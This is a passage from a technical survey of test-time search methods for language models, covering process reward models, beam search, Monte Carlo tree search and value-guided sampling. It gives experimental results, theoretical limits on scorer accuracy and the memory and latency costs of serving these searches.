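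1. Have a language model solve a problem whose answer is known, and cut its solution after each step.
2. From each cut, have the model complete the solution several times.
3. Label the step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer.
4. Train the process reward model to predict these labels from the problem and the solution so far.

Suppose six of eight completions from the third step are correct, but only one of eight from the fourth. The label drops from 0.75 to 0.125, so we can tell without reading the solution that the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

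These labels estimate value in the same sense as AlphaZero's, because they predict how the rest of the solution will go. They don't measure exactly whether a step is right, since a model may correct an error later or fail to finish a solution that has been correct so far. The labels are also rough. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight completions is typically off by about 0.18.

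*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used roll-outs after trying human labels. The available labels were for GPT-4's solutions, and a scorer trained on them was easy to fool with solutions from PaLM 2, the Google model used in the experiments.

### Sampling and search at equal budgets

Snell and colleagues compared three ways of using a process reward model on 500 competition problems. They measured the budget in complete answers and went up to 256 per problem.

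Their version of best-of-N added up the scores of all complete solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

Beam search also applied the scorer before the solutions were finished. With a budget of 16, for example, it sampled 16 first steps, kept the four with the highest scores, and sampled four continuations of each to get 16 candidates again. It ranked partial solutions by the process reward model's estimates, whereas ordinary beam search ranks them by probability. It chose the final answer the same way best-of-N did.

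Lookahead search extended each candidate by up to three more steps, using greedy decoding, and then scored the result. This should make the estimates more accurate, but with three extra steps each candidate uses four times as much of the budget, so a budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as representative of how Monte Carlo tree search would work with a fixed, already trained scorer.

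To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems into five groups by the share of solutions that were correct. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, which they attribute to errors in the scorer. On the next two groups, it consistently beat best-of-N, since the model rarely wrote a correct solution on its own and the scorer could guide it towards one. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

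Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly outperformed best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for instance 16 answers instead of 64. But this comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

### Search with stronger models

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* reports that Monte Carlo tree search routinely gains 10 to 40 per cent over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. Sampling several answers and voting on them also improves greatly on greedy decoding, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the tree search.

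One of the best-known successes is rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues introduced in January 2025. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes how it alternates between search and training. A small language model writes each step as an explanation with Python code, and running the code checks the step. Monte Carlo tree search builds solutions to 747,000 problems from these steps. The solutions are then used to train a better language model and a better process reward model for the next round. After four rounds, a system with a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 per cent on the MATH benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, and 53.3 per cent on AIME.

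This shows that search can help a small model compete with a much larger one. The comparison with o1-preview doesn't separate the benefit of searching while answering from that of training on earlier searches, which would also have improved the answers the model gives in a single attempt. Isolating the benefit of searching while answering requires a comparison with best-of-N, using the same trained model, scorer and budget.

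Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a comparison of this kind in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked with small DeepSeek reasoning models, whose solutions run to more than ten thousand tokens. These solutions have no clear division into steps, so the search uses blocks of a fixed length. To train a value model, they cut solutions to 45,000 problems at random positions and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model complete them. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished, and the value model learned to predict this label at every token. The training set had 2.5 million examples.

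During the search, the program samples two continuations of 4,096 tokens for each partial solution and keeps the better half of all the candidates. With a larger budget, it runs several searches in parallel. It then adds up the estimated values of the finished solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 120 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. All methods except the first had a budget of 256 solutions.

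| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 19.4% |
| Majority voting | 39.7% |
| Voting weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with weighted voting | 45.7% |

Search gained 26.3 points over a single sample. Plain voting contributed 20.3 of those points, the value model's weights 3.5, and the tree 2.5. The tree's share equals three of the 120 problems, and results varied by about a point between runs. The value model's guidance seems to help, because choosing blocks at random gave lower accuracy at every budget. But when the program returned the highest-valued solution instead of taking a vote, search had no such advantage over best-of-N.

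Some of the gain may come from shorter solutions. Up to half of the ordinary model's solutions hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and the value model had learned to recognize solutions that would not finish. With search, the average length fell from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024 and found that 4,096 worked best at every budget they tested. At that size, an average solution contains fewer than three blocks, so the best version of the search makes only two or three choices per solution and is closer to best-of-N than to a chess program's search.

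The same value model also guided larger DeepSeek models. For the 7-billion-parameter model with a budget of 128, search scored 56.4 per cent and plain voting 50.5 per cent. For the 14-billion-parameter model with a budget of 64, the scores were 61.0 and 59.6 per cent. These comparisons don't include weighted voting, so the tree may have contributed less than the gaps suggest. The value model was trained only on the smallest model's completions, which may explain why it helped the largest one least. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 69.8 per cent with a single attempt per problem, more than any of these searches.

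A search can also save computation by trying alternatives only where a step is difficult. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) samples one step at a time and accepts it with a probability equal to its score from a process reward model. If it rejects the step, it samples another. After 32 rejections, it can go back one step, start again or keep the best candidate so far. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the average score, so a step whose candidates average 0.9 needs about 1.1 attempts, while one whose candidates average 0.1 needs ten.

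On MATH500, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, LATTS matched beam search's best result while generating about 50 times fewer tokens. Beam search was the strongest of the standard methods tested, which included best-of-N and majority voting. With the largest budget, LATTS beat it by more than 10 per cent. The token counts cover only the Llama model's output, not the work of a scorer with seven times as many parameters, which has to process every rejected step.

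## Why does more search often stop helping?

In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search guided by a process reward model beat best-of-N at small budgets but lost its advantage at larger ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern. With a sample size of 1, search guided by a process reward model did more than 20 per cent better than ordinary sampling, but by a sample size of 16, sampling did better. In another test, sampling overtook search at 4 samples and was about 20 per cent ahead at 32. Search declined more relative to sampling on harder problems.

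A larger search is more likely to find a correct solution, but also more likely to find a wrong one with a very high score.

### How a larger pool can lower accuracy

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, and 1 per cent are wrong but so convincing that the scorer ranks them above every correct solution. The scorer ranks the other 89 per cent below every correct solution. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool contains at least one correct solution and no convincing error, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ.

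| Solutions sampled | Pool contains a correct solution | Best-of-N returns a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 30 | 96% | 71% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 5% |

Given a random correct solution and a random wrong one, this scorer ranks the correct one higher 99 per cent of the time. But a pool of 300 solutions nearly always contains one of the rare wrong solutions that outscore the correct ones, and best-of-N returns it.

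Voting offers some protection, because a convincing but wrong solution can win only if many others reach the same answer. This may be why the value-guided search of Wang, Zhou and colleagues beat best-of-N only when it ended in a vote.

### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal and colleagues derive a formula for how many candidates a beam search can usefully compare at one step. They assume that each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They also assume that one of the n candidates is correct and that its true quality is Δ higher than that of each wrong candidate.

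The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which is 0 on average. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws. For large n, this luck adds about

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

to its score, where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate's average score stays ahead as long as Δ is larger than this amount. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

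In the experiments below, a beam of width k samples k continuations of each partial solution, so it compares k² candidates at each step.

| Δ/σ | Useful candidates | Useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |

The limit depends heavily on the scorer's quality. If Δ/σ is 1.5, the limit is about 4 candidates, and halving the noise σ raises it to 91. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

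The formula overstates how easily wrong candidates displace correct ones, because real pools often contain several correct candidates and a beam keeps the best k instead of only one. The approximation also exaggerates the effect of luck in small pools. The largest of seven draws is about 1.35σ on average, while the approximation gives 1.97σ. With exact averages, it takes about 27 wrong candidates, not 7, to close a gap of 2σ.

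Under the formula's assumptions, picking the highest score beats picking at random even beyond the limit, because a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. If Δ/σ is 2 and the pool has 100 candidates, far beyond the limit of 8, the correct candidate has the highest score about a third of the time, while a random pick finds it 1 per cent of the time. The formula explains why a correct candidate is harder to identify in a larger pool, but not why search would do worse than a single sample. That happens only when the errors have a different pattern, such as the rare, very high scores in the first example.

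Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They ranked partial solutions either by perplexity, which is based on the model's own probabilities, or by scores from a process reward model.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
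| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The process reward model added 3.4 to 8.9 points, while perplexity gave no improvement. The two drops with perplexity are less certain than the lack of improvement because the standard errors are large (3.4 points for Llama at width 4).

The differences between scores can be small. At the second step of one biology question, the program compared 12 candidates and ranked a path to the wrong answer (−3.0405) above a path to the right answer (−3.0496), a difference of 0.009. In 44 per cent of the 2,770 biology selections that Dalal and colleagues examined, the two best scores were less than 0.1 apart.

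These results are consistent with the formula but don't test it closely, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They also stopped at a width of 4, where a single run on one subject took about a week on one graphics chip. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at that width for all three models, so the experiment didn't reach the point where wider search stops helping.

### Scores are least reliable where search needs them most

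The formula uses one noise level for every step, but a real scorer is usually less accurate early in a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured this on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to AIME. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model that Alibaba released for it.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
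|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best of 8 solutions | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% | 82 million |

The differences in accuracy between best-of-N, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant. The average for MCTS is low mainly because it scored 31.7 per cent on the science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, where best-of-8 scored 74.0 per cent. Without those questions, MCTS averages 73.0 per cent and best-of-8 averages 72.6. MCTS generated eleven times as many tokens for this negligible gain.

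The last row shows what a perfect scorer could have achieved with the same eight solutions. That result is 7.1 points above best-of-8, so the model often wrote a correct solution that the scorer did not rank first. Part of this gap comes from multiple-choice questions, where one of eight attempts can be right by luck.

Cinquin and colleagues then measured how well the score at each step predicted whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The average solution had about ten steps, so a tree search makes its first choices with the least reliable scores, and those choices determine which solutions it can still find. Best-of-8 avoids this problem by using only the score at the end. Their version of MCTS also used only the scores of finished solutions, which it obtained through roll-outs, and it had the best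 average rank among the tree searches.

Sampling more candidates to find steps with higher scores didn't help. A search that kept only the best next step got 71.6 per cent when it sampled 6 candidates per step and 71.2 per cent when it sampled 20. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling steps until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies another sample. Its best version got 71.4 per cent.

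Best-first search did much worse because it reached a final answer only 53 per cent of the time. It probably kept returning to solutions with few steps, since these had had little opportunity to go wrong. Best-first search by probability also keeps returning to short solutions.

The scores also correlated less with correctness on problem types missing from the scorer's training data. These results come from one model paired with one scorer, so a better scorer could change the ranking of the methods.

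### How accurate a scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had earlier tried to find the scorer accuracy at which tree search starts to help. They used CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 programming model from Meta, to write database queries and short programs that solve school mathematics problems. They simulated the scorer so that they could control its accuracy. The simulated scorer compared each output with the known answer to get its true score s, between 0 and 1. It then returned s with a chosen probability and the reversed score, 1 − s, otherwise.

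The simpler method, best-of-N with five samples, improved steadily as the scorer became more accurate. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the scorer's simulated accuracy was 80 per cent or lower, but improved sharply at 90 per cent and overtook it. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed every partial program before scoring it.

Tree search needs a more accurate scorer than best-of-N because it uses the scorer many times along each path, while best-of-N ranks each solution only once. Suppose a solution survives only if the scorer judges it correctly at five points. With 80 per cent accuracy, all five judgments are correct 33 per cent of the time, and with 90 per cent accuracy, 59 per cent of the time. A search that can backtrack will recover from some of these errors.

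The real scorers of the time mostly fell short of 90 per cent. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76 per cent of the time on two database tests and 94 per cent of the time on school mathematics. CodeLlama-13B did so between 49 and 62 per cent of the time. Both models are now obsolete, and 90 per cent is only a rough threshold because this measure differs slightly from the simulated accuracy.

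### When the search algorithm is at fault

Tree search can fail even with a perfect scorer. On one of the database tests, Chen and colleagues found 25 questions that tree search got wrong with perfect scores, but that a method that repeatedly revised a complete query got right. In 12 of these cases, the correct partial query tied with others and the search picked one of those instead. Such ties can happen early, when the search hasn't yet found a working query and every option scores zero.

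Ugadiarov and colleagues identified a different fault in the AlphaZero-style search of TS-LLM. Their version, ReSCALE, replaces the rule for choosing moves but keeps the same language model and value network. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and Game of 24 for three budget ranges.

| Search | Budget | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | Small | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| ReSCALE | Small | 55.1% | 71.6% |
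| AlphaZero-style | Medium | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| ReSCALE | Medium | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| AlphaZero-style | Large | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE | Large | 58.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem. With that budget, the AlphaZero-style search was no better than best-of-N with 32 solutions, which scored 53.4 per cent with 3,500 tokens.

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led to wrong answers and found that most visits had gone to a few moves. A move that looks good early can collect most of the visits, and so be chosen, while better moves remain almost untested. A larger search budget made this imbalance worse.

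ReSCALE divides the budget among the first moves by a method called sequential halving. With 8 possible moves and 24 simulations, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the 8 moves one simulation and drop the worse half.
2. Give each of the remaining 4 moves two simulations and drop the worse half.
3. Give each of the last 2 moves four simulations and keep the better one.

The search tests every move fairly before it can drop it, and compares the last remaining moves most carefully. ReSCALE also adds random numbers to the moves' log-probabilities, so that the initial selection varies but still favours probable moves. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method scored 60.1 per cent. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7.

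The same estimates produced steady gains under another rule, so the decline at large budgets came from how the search used them. But ReSCALE gained only half a point on GSM8K between the medium and large budgets, while using more than twice as many tokens. The language model was Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, and current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems without search.

### Why a beam can fail with exact values

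Beam search can also fail when every value estimate is exactly right. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with an artificial example. Suppose that a text has 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, and that the model gives both options a probability of one half at every step. The rewards are as follows:

- A text that starts with 0 and ends with ten 0s has a reward of 1.
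- A text that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512.
- Any other text has a reward of 0.

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A text that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0s, and nothing otherwise. Any text that starts with 1 gets 1/512. Beam search here ranks beginnings by their average reward, which is 1/1,024 after a first token of 0 and 1/512 after a first token of 1. These averages stay the same through the tenth token, when 512 possible beginnings start with 1. A beam of 512 or fewer fills up with them and can only return a text with a reward of 1/512. If the required run of 0s stays half the length of the text, the width needed to avoid this doubles with every two tokens added, and for 100 tokens it is more than 500 trillion.

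A scorer that estimates the average reward can give a low score to a partial text with a small chance of an excellent result. If it instead gave the highest reward that can still be reached, a beam of width 1 would find the text with the highest reward. But that maximum is hard to learn because a roll-out shows one typical continuation, not the best one, so process reward models trained on roll-outs estimate averages.

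Sampling can make better use of these averages than beam search. At each step, the program draws a token with a probability proportional to the model's probability times the value of the resulting text. In the example, it starts with 0 a third of the time, and from the tenth token on, the values lead it to the right ending. It therefore returns a text with a reward of 1 in a third of runs. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search does better in other cases.

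### How small errors build up, and what backtracking repairs

Value-guided sampling is exact when the values are exact, but small errors can accumulate over a long text. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the possible tokens are *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimated value is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the program chooses *a* 52.4 per cent of the time. The difference is barely noticeable in a short text, but in 10,000 tokens *a* appears about 5,240 times instead of 5,000. Chance alone would typically cause a difference of about 50. Almost none of the texts looks like a typical output of the correct sampler, although all of them are still acceptable.

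Another kind of error, a lag in the estimate, also reduces the reward. If the estimate lags by one step, it ignores the latest token, so all possible next tokens have the same estimated value and the guidance has no effect. One step later, the estimate does reflect whether the token was good, but a program that only moves forward can't go back and change the token.

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, can go back. It treats generation as a random walk on the token tree:

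1. Start at the prompt.
2. With probability one half, stay at the current text for this turn. The mathematical analysis needs these pauses.
3. Otherwise, either remove the last token or add a new one, at random. The weight for removing a token is the estimated value of the current text. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer text.
4. Stop after a fixed number of turns. If the text is unfinished at that point, start again.

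The earlier arithmetic example, in which only A-D is correct, shows the benefit. The true value of A is 0.3 and that of B is 0, but suppose the scorer estimates 0.3 for both. Ordinary value-guided sampling then starts with B 40 per cent of the time, as the unguided model does, and always finishes with a wrong answer when it does so. VGB also moves from the start to B 40 per cent of the time, but it always goes back because both continuations have a reward of 0 and therefore a weight of 0. From A, it moves to A-D or back to the start with equal probability, so it can only finish with the correct answer.

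In the long run, the walk crosses each branch equally often in both directions. A finished text has only one branch, which leads back to the text without its last token. The share of time the walk spends at a finished text therefore depends only on that text's probability and true reward. Wrong estimates for unfinished texts can slow the walk, but they don't change the proportions in which it visits finished ones.

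This guarantee holds only if the program has access to the true reward of finished texts and every estimate for an unfinished text is within a constant factor of the true value. The number of turns then grows with the square of the length H, and the walk may have to restart up to about H times. A modified version avoids this extra factor of H. For an answer of 500 tokens, H² is 250,000, compared with 500 steps for ordinary sampling. If the answer is divided into 20 reasoning steps instead of tokens, H² is 400.

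Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate only on average, but the average has to be over good outputs rather than the model's ordinary ones. If good texts begin in ways the model rarely chooses, a scorer can be very accurate on typical samples and still be useless for judging those beginnings. This matters in practice because developers usually train process reward models on a model's ordinary outputs.

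The experiments were small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated the VGB texts more coherent than those from the standard method, which blocks forbidden tokens and never backtracks. Most of the benefits required more computation.

### What theory can guarantee for beam search

For beam search, He and colleagues prove a more favourable guarantee, but it holds only if the beginning of the correct answer is always by far the most probable. Their program estimates probabilities by drawing N next tokens for each partial text, and a reward model chooses among the finished texts.

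Even under this condition, the correct answer can be lost by chance. Suppose that the correct next token has a probability of 1/50, and that 5,000 other tokens have a probability of 1/10,000 each, which adds up to half of the total. In 100 draws, about 50 of these rare tokens will appear once, which gives each an estimated probability of 1/100, a hundred times too high. The correct token has a 40 per cent chance of appearing at most once, in which case its estimated probability is no higher than that of dozens of rare tokens.

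He and colleagues construct a case where ordinary beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless the number of draws, N, is greater than C²/16, where C is 1 divided by the probability of the correct token at the hardest step. They add a filter that discards every token whose estimated probability is below a threshold. With the filter, the required number of draws grows almost in proportion to C instead of C².

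This result describes how the number of draws grows, not how many are needed in practice. For C = 50, the lower limit for ordinary beam search is 156 draws per partial text, while the proof for the filtered version requires at least 11,000 even in the best case. The ideal threshold also depends on the probability of the correct token, which isn't available to the program. A practical version instead discards tokens that appear less than 30 per cent as often as the most frequent one.

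Errors in the reward model are a greater limitation. The guarantee includes an error term of

2√(ε² / P),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error and P is the probability that the model writes the whole correct answer in one attempt. More samples or a wider beam don't reduce this term. If the correct answer has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, P is about 1/7,500. Keeping the term below 0.1 then requires an average squared error of less than about 3 in 10 million. Even where beam search needs far fewer samples than best-of-N, its demands on the reward model can therefore grow exponentially with length. He and colleagues prove that some cases really are this hard.

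Another test of the method used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters, and 500 problems that required multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. With roughly equal sampling budgets, filtered beam search solved 38.8 per cent of the problems, ordinary beam search 37.2 per cent and best-of-N 33.2 per cent.

Widening the beam kept helping, at least up to a width of 8, and it helped much more than the filter did. Ordinary beam search solved 48.2 per cent of the problems at a width of 4 and 53.6 per cent at a width of 8, with a larger total budget. At the larger width, the best filter raised the result to 55.0 per cent and the strictest lowered it to 30.0 per cent. Matrix multiplication may be unusually well suited to search by probability, because each problem has one correct result and a fixed procedure for reaching it.

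## What does tree search cost when a model is served?

Companies run language models on servers that handle many users' requests at once. There, the number of tokens a search generates is only a rough guide to the time and memory it needs, because some ways of generating a thousand tokens take far longer, or far more memory, than others.

### How a server generates text

A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one pass. During decoding, it runs once for every new token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

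For every token, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache, so each decoding pass processes only the newest token instead of the whole text.

The chip still has to read all of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory on every pass. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding*, put the weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B at 15.7 GB. A chip that reads 2,000 GB a second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's A100, needs about 8 milliseconds to read them, so it can add at most about 125 tokens a second to a single text. The arithmetic for one token takes far less time, so most of the chip's computing capacity sits idle.

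Servers use this capacity by batching, or processing the newest tokens of many requests together. The chip then reads the weights once for the whole batch, though it also has to read each request's cache. If each of 100 requests has a 0.33 GB cache, a pass reads about 49 GB and takes 24 milliseconds, so the server produces 100 tokens in three times the time it needs for one.

The branches of a tree can share a batch, as separate requests can. They add little time while the server has spare capacity, but on a busy server they take the place of other users' requests.

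### What each branch adds to the cache

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. For each token, a layer stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers apiece and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB per token.

A text of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 1 GB for its cache. Chan and colleagues give 2.5 GB for this length, which is more than the cache alone should take.

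Suppose the branches of a search share their first 2,000 tokens, including the prompt, and each branch has added 500 tokens of its own. An 80 GB chip has about 64 GB left after loading the weights. The table shows how many of these searches fit in the remaining memory.

| Live branches | Cache, no sharing | Requests that fit | Cache, shared beginning | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 GB | 195 | 0.33 GB | 195 |
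| 16 | 5.2 GB | 12 | 1.3 GB | 48 |
| 64 | 21 GB | 3 | 4.5 GB | 14 |

Sharing saves a lot of memory, but a search with 64 branches still takes the space of about 14 ordinary requests.

Independent samples share only the prompt, so the server can set up the sharing once. In tree search, the shared part changes constantly as the search drops and splits branches. Chan and colleagues store all the branches in one cache arranged as a prefix tree, or trie, in which each shared token appears once. A mask stops the network from using tokens that belong to other branches. Rearranging a chip's memory is slow, so the program lets tokens from dropped branches accumulate and clears them periodically.

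They tested this on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, against the beam search in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which keeps a separate cache for every beam. The table gives peak memory per token of text, excluding the weights, and speed in tokens per second.

| Task and average prompt | Beam width | Memory, separate | Memory, shared | Speed, greedy | Speed, separate | Speed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
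| News summaries, 910 tokens | 15 | 19.95 MB | 1.55 MB | 8.96 | 4.32 | 6.14 |
| Meeting summaries, 4,133 tokens | 9 | 13.21 MB | 1.56 MB | 7.17 | 2.37 | 5.15 |
| Programming, 181 tokens | 15 | 16.16 MB | 3.31 MB | 9.11 | 6.13 | 6.21 |

Sharing the cache brought memory use on the two summary tasks close to that of greedy decoding, which used 1.41 and 1.68 MB. It saved less in programming, where the prompts are short and the branches have less in common. At a width of 15, the meeting summaries did not fit in memory with separate caches. The peak memory figures include a large temporary table that the standard program builds for every beam while it reads the prompt, so they overstate the difference between the caches themselves.

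Even with sharing, beam search ran at only about 70 per cent of greedy decoding's speed. That slowdown is modest for up to 15 times the computation, which is consistent with the chip having idle capacity. On a full server, the extra computation would slow decoding more.

### Total tokens and delay

The total number of tokens determines most of the server's work. The delay for the user also depends on the longest dependent sequence, which is the longest chain of tokens that must be generated one after another. The table compares three ways of solving a problem, assuming each pass takes 8 milliseconds.

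| Method | Total tokens | Longest dependent sequence | Shortest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent solutions of 500 tokens | 4,000 | 500 | 4.0 seconds |
| Beam search with eight branches and ten steps | 4,000 | 900 | 7.2 seconds |
| MCTS with eight simulations of 300 new tokens | 2,400 | 2,400 | 19.2 seconds |

Each branch in this beam search writes 50 tokens per step on average, but the branch that writes the most in each step writes 90. The search can't choose which branches to keep until that branch finishes the step, so the others wait. The search also has to wait for the scorer after every step, whereas best-of-N needs the scorer only once, at the end.

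MCTS generates the fewest tokens in this example but takes the longest, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. Searching over single tokens requires many more of these sequential steps. In the earlier example, token-level MCTS needed 25,000 passes for a 500-token answer. If those passes run one after another, the delay is 200 seconds instead of 4.

Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, built a program that weighs both costs when it picks a method for each mathematics problem. It maximizes

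expected accuracy − λ₁ × tokens − λ₂ × seconds,

where λ₁ and λ₂ state how much the user minds each cost. With low penalties, the program often picked beam search, which was the most accurate method but used far more computation than the others. It then got almost half the problems right, at about 40 seconds each. As the penalties rose, it moved most problems to voting or best-of-N with fewer samples.

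### Beam search on a busy server

In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on a 3-billion-parameter model with four or eight branches and used a process reward model to score every step. When the server handled one problem at a time, waiting took up a median of 20 to 55 per cent of the running time, and more for harder problems.

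In speculative search, a branch that finishes early starts its next step before the scorer selects which branches to keep. This removes most of the waiting but wastes work on branches that the scorer later rejects. With a beam of four, the average number of active branches per request rose from about three to six. The scorer ran two to three times as often, on smaller batches, and interrupted text generation each time.

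Speculation sped up generation on a lightly loaded server but slowed it on a busy one. Jeong and colleagues put the turning point at 8 simultaneous requests in one place and 32 in another, both small numbers for a public service.

Their own system, SpecScale, drops a branch once enough others have outscored it, and collects steps from several requests before running the scorer. It also avoids repeated computation. If four branches all read "Paris is the city", the program runs the network once and draws four next tokens from the resulting probabilities. If three of the draws are "of" and one is "that", it has only two different texts to continue. At a temperature of 0.8, 25 to 50 per cent of the tokens in a step were common to several branches.

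With eight branches on competition mathematics, SpecScale generated 1.51 times as many tokens per second as standard beam search for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 1.43 times as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of the time that standard beam search takes is therefore avoidable. But Jeong and colleagues compared only versions of beam search, so the experiment doesn't measure how much slower beam search still is than independent sampling.

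### Can MCTS be cheaper than beam search?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* that MCTS with 12 simulations generated fewer tokens than beam search with a width of 8. It was also slightly more accurate on MATH500, scoring 75.3 per cent against 72.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 88.3 against 87.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They explain that MCTS concentrates on promising branches, while beam search generates a fixed number of candidates at every step.

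The compute that beam search needs depends on the version. Kim and colleagues write that the compute for theirs grows with the square of the width, which suggests that a width of 8 means sampling eight continuations for each of eight branches, or 64 candidates per step. Many versions sample far fewer. In the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues described earlier, MCTS generated more than four times as many tokens as beam search with a width of 4.

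MCTS also had shorter delays than beam search on a busy server, even though its simulations run one after another. Kim and colleagues found that the p99 delay, the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish, was on average 1.64 times as long for beam search as for MCTS. Requests spend part of that time in a queue, which moves faster when each request needs fewer tokens. The longest chain of steps that must run in order sets a request's minimum delay, but under heavy load the total work can affect the delay more.

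Some requests still took very long, and Kim and colleagues shortened these in two ways. One was to stop a search early, either because a solution had scored well enough or because none was likely to. A solution's score was the product of its step scores, each between 0 and 1, so it could never rise as steps were added. If the acceptance threshold is 0.3 and every open branch has fallen below it, no branch can reach the threshold by continuing. This rule applied to only about 5 per cent of MATH500 problems, so they relaxed it to ignore branches with a poor first step. Together, the two kinds of early stopping cut the p99 delay by a factor of 1.49 on average.

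The other way was to run several simulations of one search in parallel, but a new simulation then has to choose its route before the results of the others arrive. Kim and colleagues count unfinished simulations as visits, which lowers the exploration bonus of moves already being examined. In the earlier example with moves X, Y and Z, an ordinary search returned to X after two poor results from Y. A parallel search with this rule would send eight simulations through Y before the ninth tried X, because the poor results would not have arrived yet.

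Parallel simulations cut the average p99 delay by a further factor of 1.07. But in one of the four combinations of model and test, they reduced requests completed per second by a fifth, because most problems in that combination needed only a few simulations.

### Search with a fixed token budget

Limiting the tokens per request makes costs predictable, but a tree search can reach the limit with many unfinished branches and no answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, using two Llama models on MATH500. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, an MCTS-based method called DPTS produced an answer, right or wrong, for only 29 per cent of the problems with the smaller model and 26 per cent with the larger. With 10,000 tokens, it still produced no answer for about 30 per cent.

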